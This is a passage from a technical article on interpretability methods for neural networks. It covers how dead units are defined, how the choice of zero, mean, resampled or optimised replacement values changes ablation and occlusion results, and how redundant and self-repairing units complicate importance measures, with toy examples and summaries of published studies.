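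They replace the activation in the score with the size of the gradient and reset the units with the lowest scores. This improved performance in several newer agents and did about as well as ReDo in simple networks. The printed formula uses the gradient with respect to the unit's output, which need not be zero for a dead ReLU unit, because the ReLU blocks the gradient only on its way to the incoming weights. The measure presumably uses the gradients of the weights instead. Either way, the score tests whether a unit is still learning, and a unit that has already learned something useful may also receive very little gradient.

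*Aurora* (2026) similarly redefines dead neurons for language models trained with Muon, a method for updating weights. It counts neurons as dead if they persistently receive both weak gradients and small updates. A modified version of Muon that evens out the updates left no dead neurons and lowered the validation loss.

### When zero is not the lowest output

Most of these definitions rely on ReLU's exact zeros, but many current networks use smoother functions. Two common ones are

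$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Both approach zero for very negative sums, but they dip below it first, to about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. Zeroing a unit at the bottom of the dip raises its output instead of switching it off. These functions also have some slope for most negative sums, so a unit is less likely to get completely stuck.

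In many language models the hidden layer is a SwiGLU block, which multiplies two sums, one of them passed through SiLU:

$$h_k = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot g_k)\,(x \cdot u_k).$$

Here $g_k$ and $u_k$ are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) deactivates such a neuron by setting the product $h_k$ to zero. The product has no lowest value, because the second factor can be any number. If the first sum is −1, SiLU gives about −0.27, and a second factor of 5 makes the product −1.34. With ReLU in place of SiLU, the product would be exactly zero.

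Cetin and colleagues trained the ReLU and SiLU versions without a penalty. An average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on each token with ReLU, while all 5,632 were active with SiLU. Counting exact zeros would therefore find no dead neurons in the SiLU model, even if some neurons had little effect on its output.

An alternative is to count neurons whose output stays close to zero, though what counts as close depends on the neuron. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that one neuron's ordinary level may be near 0 and another's near 3, and one may vary by tenths and another by tens. Because Voita and colleagues found that activations depend on position, Wilam measures each neuron's ordinary level and spread separately for different kinds of position in the input. Zeroing a neuron that stays near 3 changes the next layer's input much more than zeroing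 one that stays near 0, even though the first neuron is no more informative.

An activation threshold alone cannot show that a neuron has no effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) calls a neuron dead if its highest activation on a set of test images is below 0.01. By this rule, every neuron in the last block of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, was dead. But vision transformers normally use GELU, so a neuron's output could stay below the threshold and still vary between −0.17 and 0, and later layers could use that variation. Deleting the whole block did not change accuracy, which showed that the block was not needed for classification.

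## What to put in place of the removed value

Removing an activation or a pixel always means replacing it with another number, because the next layer still multiplies its inputs by its weights. Ablation and occlusion therefore both measure the difference between an original value and a replacement, and the result depends on the replacement as much as on the original. In the three-unit network from the opening section, a different replacement turns unit $b$ from the most important unit into the least important.

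### Zeroing removes an average and a deviation

Choose a reference set of images, and let $m_k$ be the average activation of unit $k$ over that set. On any one image, the activation is this average plus a deviation:

$$h_k(x) = m_k + \delta_k(x).$$

Zeroing the unit removes both parts. Mean ablation sets the unit to $m_k$, so it removes only the deviation. With a linear readout, the two effects are

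$$A_k^{\text{zero}}(x) = v_k m_k + v_k \delta_k(x), \qquad A_k^{\text{mean}}(x) = v_k \delta_k(x).$$

If the four images of the opening example are equally common, the averages are 0.5 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0.25 for $c$. On the image (1, 1), zeroing gave effects of 2, 3 and 0. Mean ablation gives $2(1 - 0.5) = 1$ for $a$, $3(1 - 1) = 0$ for $b$ and $-4(0 - 0.25) = 1$ for $c$. Unit $b$ now has no effect because it always equals its average. Unit $c$ now has an effect, even though its value on this image is 0, because raising it to its average lowers the output by 1.

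These signed effects average to zero over the reference set because the deviations do. To compare units over many images, we can average the squared change in the output instead. We can also use this average to compare zero and mean ablation with resample ablation, which gives the unit the value it takes on another image. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the unit's activation and the other image is an independent random draw, the average squared changes are $v_k^2(m_k^2 + \sigma_k^2)$ for zero, $v_k^2\sigma_k^2$ for the mean and $2v_k^2\sigma_k^2$ for resampling.

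| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $b$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Resampling changes the output more than the mean does because it removes the unit's own deviation and adds one from an unrelated image.

The results also depend on the reference set. If half of the images were (0, 1), the average of $c$ would be 0.5 and its mean-ablation effect on (1, 1) would double to 2. If none of the images were (0, 1), the effect would be 0. A mean-ablation result therefore needs a named reference set, as does a claim that a unit is dead.

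### When zero is a familiar value

A ReLU unit that is off for most images has often sent zeros to the next layer during training. Zeroing it on an image where it is active therefore gives the next layer a familiar input, the same value it receives when the unit's feature is absent. If a unit outputs either zero or one fixed positive number, zeroing it causes a smaller average squared change than resampling exactly when the unit is on for less than half of the images. In the table, zeroing causes the smaller change for $c$, and the two changes are equal for $a$, which is on for exactly half of the images.

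If a unit's activation is always between 3 and 5, the next layer has never received a zero from it. Zeroing the unit puts its contribution to each sum in that layer outside the range seen in training, which may switch other units on or off. The measured loss then combines the effect of removing the unit's information with the network's response to an input it was never trained to handle.

A replacement value that is ordinary for one unit can still be unusual in combination with the values of other units. For example, if two units always switch on together, zero is an ordinary value for each, but zeroing one while the other is on creates a state that no image produces.

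### Zero weights do not always give a zero activation

Zeroing a unit's incoming weights and bias, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did, silences it in AlexNet but not in the many later networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel between the filter and the ReLU. In a trained network, batch normalisation turns the filter's output $z$ into

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

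where $\mu$ and $s$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation as recorded during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With all the filter's weights and its bias at zero, $z$ is 0 for every image, and the channel outputs

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\right).$$

If $\mu = -2$, $s = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the "removed" channel outputs 2.5 at every position of every image. Its normal average before the ReLU is $\beta$, or 0.5, so the experimenter has fixed it two standard deviations above its average. The channel no longer carries information about the image, but the experimenter didn't choose the replacement value, which depends on $\mu$ and the other constants and so differs from channel to channel. An experimenter who wants a zero has to overwrite the activation after the ReLU, or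 set both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero.

### Why the mean did more damage on CIFAR-10

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed increasing numbers of feature maps, setting each one either to zero or to its average, computed separately at each position. Zeroing did significantly less damage than using the average. This is surprising at first, because in the table above, using the mean never causes a larger change than the other replacements.

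One possible explanation is that a small average squared change doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its output weight is 1, and any change of more than 0.5 in the output makes the network's answer wrong. Zeroing the unit changes the output only on the one image in ten, so accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. The unit's mean is 1, so mean ablation changes the output by 1 on nine images in ten and by 9 on the tenth, which makes every answer wrong. Yet mean ablation has the smaller average squared change, 9 compared with 10 for zeroing.

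Mean ablation could be even less realistic when it removes many such units together. If there are 100 of them, a typical image strongly activates about ten. Mean ablation gives every removed unit a weak activation of 1 at the same time, which no real image does. Zeroing some of the units leaves fewer strong activations, as an image with fewer of these features would.

Morcos and colleagues point out that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes could severely harm performance. That fits this explanation, but they don't test whether the explanation accounts for their result. If it does, the advantage of zeroing should be largest for units that are usually off, and it may disappear or reverse for units that are usually on.

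### Searching for the least harmful constant

There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network's components, as Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out. One alternative they mention is optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. It replaces the activation with whichever constant gives the network the lowest average loss $L$:

$$a_k^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L\big(f(x \text{ with } h_k = a),\, y\big)\big],$$

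where $y$ is the correct answer for image $x$. The unit's importance is the loss with this constant minus the loss of the intact network.

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than the optimal constant on the same data. Resampling the value from randomly chosen images can't give a lower expected loss either, because that expected loss is an average of the losses for many constants. Any loss beyond that of the optimal constant comes from the particular value inserted. The increase in loss that remains with the optimal constant comes from the unit no longer varying with the image.

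The opening example, in which the network should answer "no" only to (0, 1), shows the difference if we count wrong answers as the loss. Zeroing $b$ or $c$ alone makes one of the four answers wrong. Setting $b$ to 1 makes all four answers correct, so its optimal-ablation effect is zero. No constant does this for $c$, because when $c$ is fixed the network computes the same output for (0, 1) and (0, 0), whose correct answers differ. So $c$ is the only one of the three units that must vary for the network to answer correctly.

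The best constant can be close to zero or close to the mean. For $b$ it is the mean, but for the rarely active unit in the CIFAR-10 discussion it is any number within half a point of zero. However, the experimenter has to search for the constant separately for every unit or group of units. The search should use different images from those used to measure the effect, since a tuned constant may fit quirks of the sample. This matters more when the "unit" is a whole feature map with one constant per position, because there are more constants to tune.

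### Zero, mean and counterfactual values in language models

Several 2026 studies of language models compared replacement values directly. Their main conclusions were mostly the same whichever value was used, but the effect sizes often changed.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on different neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each task consists of pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance (about 1,770 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B). They then replaced each selected neuron's value with its value on the other prompt of the pair. This is resample ablation with a matched input, which they call counterfactual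 ablation. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three replacement values, removing a domain's neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, so the finding that the domains use different neurons doesn't depend on which value is used. The choice does affect how strong the separation looks. With counterfactual values, removing language neurons did 49 times as much damage to other language tasks as to the other domains, compared with about 10 times with the mean and 12 times with zero.

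Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values do the most damage because they are misleading, not just uninformative. A prompt counts as correct when the model ranks its answer above the answer to the other prompt in the pair, so activations from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. The way the neurons were selected probably adds to the difference, because the importance estimates approximated the counterfactual effect. Neurons chosen by their estimated mean-ablation effect might have produced larger drops in the middle column.

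Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation on neurons and on two kinds of larger component, attention heads (which bring information from other tokens to the current one) and whole feed-forward blocks. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For each task they identified a "circuit", a set of neurons or components that often ranked as important for it. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

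With neurons, the average gap was 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. A second method of choosing the neurons gave 26.8 and 30.7. With heads and blocks, the gaps were only 0.7 and 1.6 points with the first method, and 5.4 and 6.9 with the second. Both replacements therefore support the conclusion that the neuron circuits are far more specific to a task than the larger components. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the method.

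The choice of reference set may explain why neuron circuits look more specific under mean ablation. Li and Subramani averaged each activation over altered prompts from the task they were testing. When they ablated another task's circuit, its neurons received values normal for the tested task, which should do less damage than setting them to zero. An average over general text might have given a different gap in specificity between the two methods.

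### Stable results and constant outputs

The choice can also depend on how consistent the results are across training runs. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ablated neurons in models that score responses by how much people would prefer them. They tested six model sizes and three kinds of training, with three training runs for each combination. In 17 of the 18 combinations, accuracy varied more between runs after mean ablation than after zero ablation, so they used zero ablation.

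Some of the mean-ablation results are strange. Average accuracy was 6.69% in one combination, although guessing between the two responses would give about 50%. In another it was 79.38%, higher than the intact models' 72.1% on validation data. The first result could mean that the ablation reversed the models' preferences, or that many responses received equal scores and the evaluation counted ties as errors. Both possibilities are worth checking before treating the variation as a general weakness of mean ablation.

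Stability also doesn't show that zero ablation measures the right thing. Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activation, and zeroing a neuron removes that average as well as any deviation from it. A neuron with a high but nearly constant activation would rank near the top and could have a large, stable zero-ablation effect while carrying almost no information about the response. Mean ablation would barely change its activation.

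Attention heads raise a similar problem, because a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors with no ReLU at the end, so zero isn't a natural resting value. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set heads' outputs to zero to find the heads that matter for particular skills. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing five heads lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points and on general benchmarks by only 1.0. The small drop on general benchmarks makes it unlikely that these zeros simply disrupted the whole model.

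Other heads had much broader effects. Zeroing one head in the second layer lowered accuracy by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on general benchmarks. The model often repeated a single sentence on the mathematics problems, and it printed strings of punctuation on one programming test. Bair and colleagues suggest that such "universal heads" support functions needed for any coherent output.

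Some of these heads may instead provide a constant that later layers depend on. Bair and colleagues found that a universal head in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. This marker is the same for every prompt, so the head's output could be almost constant, like that of unit $b$. Zeroing this head lowered programming accuracy by 47.0 points. If replacing its output with the average did little damage, the later layers would need the constant but not any information the head carries about the prompt.

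### Pixels have no "off" value

The choice is harder for pixels, because black, grey and blur can all appear in an image. In the opening example, covering a patch set it to 0. Covering $p_1$ this way has no effect on the image (0, 1), because the patch is already dark. Setting $p_1$ to 1 turns the image into (1, 1) and raises the output from −1 to 5. The darkness of $p_1$ matters here because it allows $c$ to activate, but a black cover can't reveal this. An average grey of 0.5 does reveal it, raising the output to 2, although no image in the example contains a grey patch.

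In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues showed that blacking out parts of an image can bias a classifier's predictions, so an explanation based on those predictions partly describes the black areas. They proposed using vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, and leaving the removed patches out of the list. This avoids choosing a replacement colour, though a shorter list may still differ from the inputs of a network trained only on complete ones.

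A different approach is to train a network on the replacement so that it becomes familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to test methods that rank pixels by importance. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every ImageNet training and test image with the average colour of a sample of 2,000 images, then trained a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, this classifier should do badly, because the most useful pixels are gone.

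As a baseline, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random. A network trained on images with 90% of their pixels removed still reached 63.71% accuracy, compared with 76.16% for one trained on intact images. With 99% removed, accuracy was 45.40%.

The pixels that remain help explain these results. A random 10% of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixels spread over the whole picture, as many as in a complete 71 × 71 image. A random 1% is about as many as in a 22 × 22 image. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a scattered sample preserves much of the scene. Covering one connected region with the same area as the removed pixels could hide an entire object, but Hooker and colleagues did not test this.

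In a comparison using three ranking methods, accuracy fell much further without retraining than with it at every fraction of pixels removed. Some of an ordinary network's drop in accuracy therefore occurs because it wasn't trained on images full of grey dots, so the drop doesn't measure how much useful information the removed pixels contained. The same caution applies to an occlusion map, though the problem may be smaller because a single patch leaves most of the image unchanged.

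A test that involves retraining no longer tests the original network. The new network can learn to use evidence that the first one ignored, much as the networks that Zeiler and Fergus retrained without a layer learned to work without it. If a classifier relied entirely on a dog's ears, covering the ears would ruin its predictions, but a new network could learn to recognise the dog by its legs. The ears would then seem unimportant under ROAR because the task can be done without them, even though the original classifier relied on them.

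The holes can also leak information. When a ranking method chooses which pixels to remove, the arrangement of the holes depends on the image and may trace the outline of the object, which a retrained network could learn to recognise. This might partly explain why, in the study, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by a simple gradient method left accuracy at 67.76%, higher than after random removal. Averaging the squares of many noisy gradient estimates gave a far better ranking, and accuracy fell to 10.79%.

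### Choosing the replacement by the question

No replacement is neutral for every purpose. A constant can contain no information about the current image and still be a value the unit never takes. A value from another image is one the unit does take, but it carries that image's content and may not fit the other activations. The optimal constant is optimal only for the loss measure and dataset used to choose it. Retraining lets the network adapt to the replacement, but the test then measures a different network from the original.

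The more useful approach is to decide what the experiment should find out, and then choose the replacement that corresponds to it.

| Question | Replacement |
|---|---|
| What happens if an engineer deletes this unit and changes nothing else? | Zero, applied after the ReLU |
| Could a constant do this unit's job? | The mean or the optimal constant |
| Does this unit carry the difference between two particular inputs? | Its value on the other input |
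| What would the network do if this object were absent? | A plausible background |
| Do the remaining pixels contain enough information for the task? | A fixed colour, with retraining |

The average camera image that Dai and colleagues used to cover the ball is an attempt at a plausible background.

Running two replacements on the same unit often shows more than either alone. If zeroing causes a large loss and the mean causes almost none, the network probably uses the unit as an offset. If zeroing doesn't change the output for an image but the mean does, the unit is already zero there, and that zero may matter, as with $c$ on (1, 1). If both have large effects, the network probably depends on the unit varying with the image, although both values could also be ones that the layers above rarely receive. Trying a value that the unit often takes on other images would help to rule that out.

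## Units that cover for one another

Zeroing a unit measures what the network loses while all its other units still work. If another unit carries the same information, that loss can be zero even though the network needs the information for every answer.

Suppose two hidden units both copy one patch of the image, so $h_1 = h_2 = p$, and the output is

$$g = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2).$$

When the patch is bright, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Zeroing either unit lowers the sum to 1, and the output stays at 1. Zeroing both units or covering the patch lowers the output to 0. An experimenter who zeroed the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the occlusion map has a hot spot on the patch they both copy.

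The duplication can also be in the image. Suppose the output is the activation of a single unit $h = \max(p_1, p_2)$, and the same cue appears in both patches. Covering either patch doesn't change the output, because the other patch keeps the unit at 1, but zeroing the unit lowers the output by 1. In this case, ablation reveals the dependence, while occlusion reveals it only if both patches are covered together.

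Zeroing a unit can change the output even when the unit has an exact copy. If the output were $h_1 + h_2$, zeroing one copy would lower it from 2 to 1. In the first example, the output stays at 1 because it can't exceed 1. Even when zeroing a copy halves the score, accuracy may not change, because the network may still give the same answer.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this problem overdetermination and argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes that act at the same time and have the same effect. These tests are based on a theory of causation associated with the philosopher David Lewis, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Either copy is enough to produce the output, so neither counts as a cause under this test.

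### Copies, backups and opponents

Both copies are active before the experiment, and neither changes when the other is zeroed. In self-repair, by contrast, a later component changes its output in response to the ablation, within the same run. For example, suppose $h_1$ copies the patch as before, a unit in the next layer computes $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(p - h_1)$, and the output is $h_1 + h_2$. Normally $h_2$ is 0, but it rises to 1 and restores the output if the experimenter zeroes $h_1$.

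A later unit can also partly cancel an earlier one. Let $h_2 = 0.7h_1$ and let the output be $h_1 - h_2$. For a bright patch, $h_1 = 1$ and the output is 0.3. The first unit adds 1 to the output, but zeroing it lowers the output by only 0.3, because $h_2$ also falls to zero and no longer subtracts 0.7.

| Second unit | Cost of zeroing $h_1$ | Cost of zeroing $h_2$ | Cost of zeroing both | $h_2$ when $h_1$ is zeroed |
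|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Opponent | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | Falls from 0.7 to 0 |

The three ablations lower performance by the same amounts for a copy as for a backup, so telling the two apart requires recording $h_2$ before and after the ablation. The backup in this example is inactive on every ordinary image, so it would look dead even with an unlimited test set.

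### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers of a language model compensated for an ablated one. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Every attention layer and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for each possible next token. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring token.

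McGrath and colleagues applied resample ablation to one whole layer at a time, using 15 replacement prompts for each test. They expected the total effect of the ablation to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, and larger if later layers depended on its output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the preferred token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

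That 70% therefore combines the response of backup units with that of units that opposed the token. The balance shifts with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from feed-forward blocks that opposed the token less. Compensation also followed the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, with 92% of the variance explained. The name "Hydra" suggests new heads replacing old ones, which describes the earlier layers better than layer 23.

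### How much of the repair is a backup switching on?

Some self-repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup or opposing component. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Suppose the total is the vector (3, 4), the first number counts towards the right answer, and the model divides by the vector's length. The score for the right answer is then 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a component that contributed (1, 2) leaves (2, 2), whose length is about 2.83, so the score rises to about 0.71 even though the component had added to the first number.

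Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed such rises when they zeroed an attention head in the last layer of a small model. They ablated single heads on general text in several model families and roughly estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The type of ablation affected how often rescaling amplified what remained. Among the tokens where one head contributed most, this happened on 100% with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Self-repair varied so much from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect, that they doubt it has a single explanation.

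In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent backups are components that already responded to the signal before it was ablated. They tested four language models on judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to its value for the opposite verdict. They reasoned that a backup would stay at its resting level until the signal fell below some threshold, whereas a fixed response would change linearly with the signal.

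Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. This is good evidence against a threshold, but a backup can work without one. In the table's backup example, $h_2 = 1 - h_1$ when the patch is bright, so $h_2$ also rises in a straight line as $h_1$ falls. It differs from an opponent because it contributes nothing at rest. The examples Ahmad and colleagues feature oppose the verdict in the intact model, so they fit the opponent description better. But all 81 candidates came from a search for components that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the counts don't show how common opponents are in general.

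Layers often oppose one another even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer should therefore remove some of the opposition to it. This can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern, and the best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small.

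### Finding backups by removing the main components first

GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified three main heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the lead of "Mary" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were thus already contributing before the ablation and contributed more in response to it.

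Gong and colleagues tested whether they could find the eight backups without using the known labels. They ablated every other head twice, once with the main heads intact and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{main heads intact}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output distribution when head $u$ is ablated. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5.

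| Replacement value | AUC, single ablation | AUC, growth |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another position or prompt | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with the same mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The subtraction is essential because some heads have large effects both before and after the main heads are removed. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave an AUC of 0.758 with zero ablation. The choice of main heads also matters, since the AUC fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

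An AUC of 0.941 still leaves a fair number of mistakes when only 8 of 141 candidates are backups, and only four of the top eight heads were backups. On other mechanisms, growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The experimenter must also know the main components in advance. Growth doesn't distinguish copies from backups either, since in both toy examples the effect of $h_2$ grows from 0 to 1 once $h_1$ is removed.

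### What carries over to image networks

The evidence for self-repair so far concerns attention heads, neurons and whole layers in language models, not channels in an image classifier. At least one mechanism, a change in the normalisation divisor after an ablation, should be absent from many convolutional networks, because batch normalisation uses a fixed divisor once training ends.

Image networks show evidence of hidden dependence between blocks. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone. This could happen without shared information if the network tolerates one small disturbance but not several. However, shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded far less, which suggests that the blocks cover for one another's content. The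 evidence is weaker for neighbouring pairs of blocks, because shuffled disturbances that kept the alignment between the two blocks reproduced most of the compounding.

An experimenter could zero suspected groups of channels together, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 256 channels has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this by averaging a unit's effect over many partly ablated networks. They borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are working. The value of unit $i$ is

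$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

This is the same as switching the units on in a random order and averaging the improvement when unit $i$ joins. In the first example, $h_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins before $h_2$, and adds nothing if $h_2$ is already on. Its value is therefore $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \frac{1}{2}$, and so is the value of $h_2$. The two values add up to the whole output, whereas single ablation gives each unit zero. The same formula works for regions of an image, and gives each patch in the second example a value of $\frac{1}{2}$.

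Ghorbani and Zou used mean ablation to apply the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. They also looked for filters that mattered to particular classes. For the four classes they show, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally did more damage than removing those with the largest single-ablation effects.

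Computing the exact value requires measuring performance for every possible subset of units, so they sampled random orders instead. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They put the total at about 45 million forward passes. That figure may be a mistake, because 3,000 sampled orders of at most 1,500 filters come to at most 4.5 million evaluations, each on a batch of 128 images. Zeroing each filter once would take only 17,216 evaluations.

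The equal split in the toy example also overstates how much credit the method gives redundant units in a large network. Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are removed at random. If we remove filters in random order, a filter without a copy can affect performance only if it is removed before the network fails, which happens in about 10% of orders. A filter with one copy has an effect only if both are removed within that first 10% and the copy is removed first, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. If the loss is the same size, the filter with a copy gets about a twentieth of the credit that a filter without one gets, instead of half. The critical filters that Ghorbani and Zou found are therefore likely to be ones that few others can replace.

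### Should a redundant unit count as important?

For someone pruning a network, either copy in the first example is unimportant, because deleting it saves computation without hurting performance. Once it is gone, though, the remaining copy is essential. Deleting every unit that had no effect when ablated alone would remove both copies and ruin the network, so the experimenter has to measure again after each deletion.

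An explanation of the network's answer should include both copies, since both carry the cue and feed the sum that produces the answer. A silent backup is a harder case because its Shapley value in the toy example is one half, the same as that of the unit it replaces, although it contributes nothing to any answer of the intact network. It should be included when predicting what the network will do after damage, but not when explaining how the intact network reached its answer.

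In discussing the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues also ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact model or with the components that compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda worry less about the practical consequences when the aim is only to find the important components, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their measured effects shrink. This reasoning fails when repair is complete, or when two units carry the same cue and either is enough.

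## Measuring how much of a region's effect passes through one unit

An occlusion map can show that a region affects the class score, and an ablation can show that a unit does, but neither shows whether the region acts through that unit. The limit appears in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), a study of classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in training images. In nearly every test, masking regions that seemed relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than masking random regions. Masking the shortcut regions had weaker effects and sometimes improved accuracy. The masks could not show where in the network the shortcut information travelled.

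Combining the two interventions can help. Measure the occlusion effect once in the intact network and once with unit $k$ held at zero, and subtract:

$$S_{k,p}(x) = O_p(x) - O_p^{\,h_k=0}(x).$$

This takes four runs, using the original image and the covered image, each with the unit unchanged and with it set to zero. Rearranging the four outputs gives $A_k(x) - A_k(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$, so the share is also the change in the unit's ablation effect when the region is covered.

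In the opening example, covering $p_1$ on the image (1, 1) lowers the output by 6 points. With $a$ held at zero, covering $p_1$ lowers the output from 3 to −1, a drop of 4, so $a$'s share is 6 − 4 = 2. With $b$ held at zero, the output falls from 2 to −4, a drop of 6, so $b$'s share is 0. With $c$ held at zero, it falls from 5 to 3, a drop of 2, so $c$'s share is 4. In this example, the shares sum to the full 6 points.

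### Why the shares need not add up

The sum is exact because the example's readout is linear. In a deeper network, the effect of one unit can depend on the others. With the two copies from the previous section, where the output is $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, covering the patch lowers the output by 1 point whether or not one copy is held at zero, so both shares are 0. If the output is instead $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which requires both copies, holding either at zero removes the whole effect. Each share is then 1, so the shares sum to 2, although the total effect is 1.

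The unit can also be held at a value other than zero. One option is to run the covered image with the unit frozen at its value from the whole image, and see how much of the loss disappears. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) does this with whole layers, in networks that compress data into a short code. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) does the reverse, running the whole image with the unit's value taken from the covered one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which studies the same operations in transformers, calls the first "denoising" and the second "noising".

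With a linear readout, all three procedures give $v_k D_{k,p}(x)$. If the output of the opening example passes through one more ReLU, the procedures give different answers, and the total effect of covering $p_1$ falls from 6 to 5.

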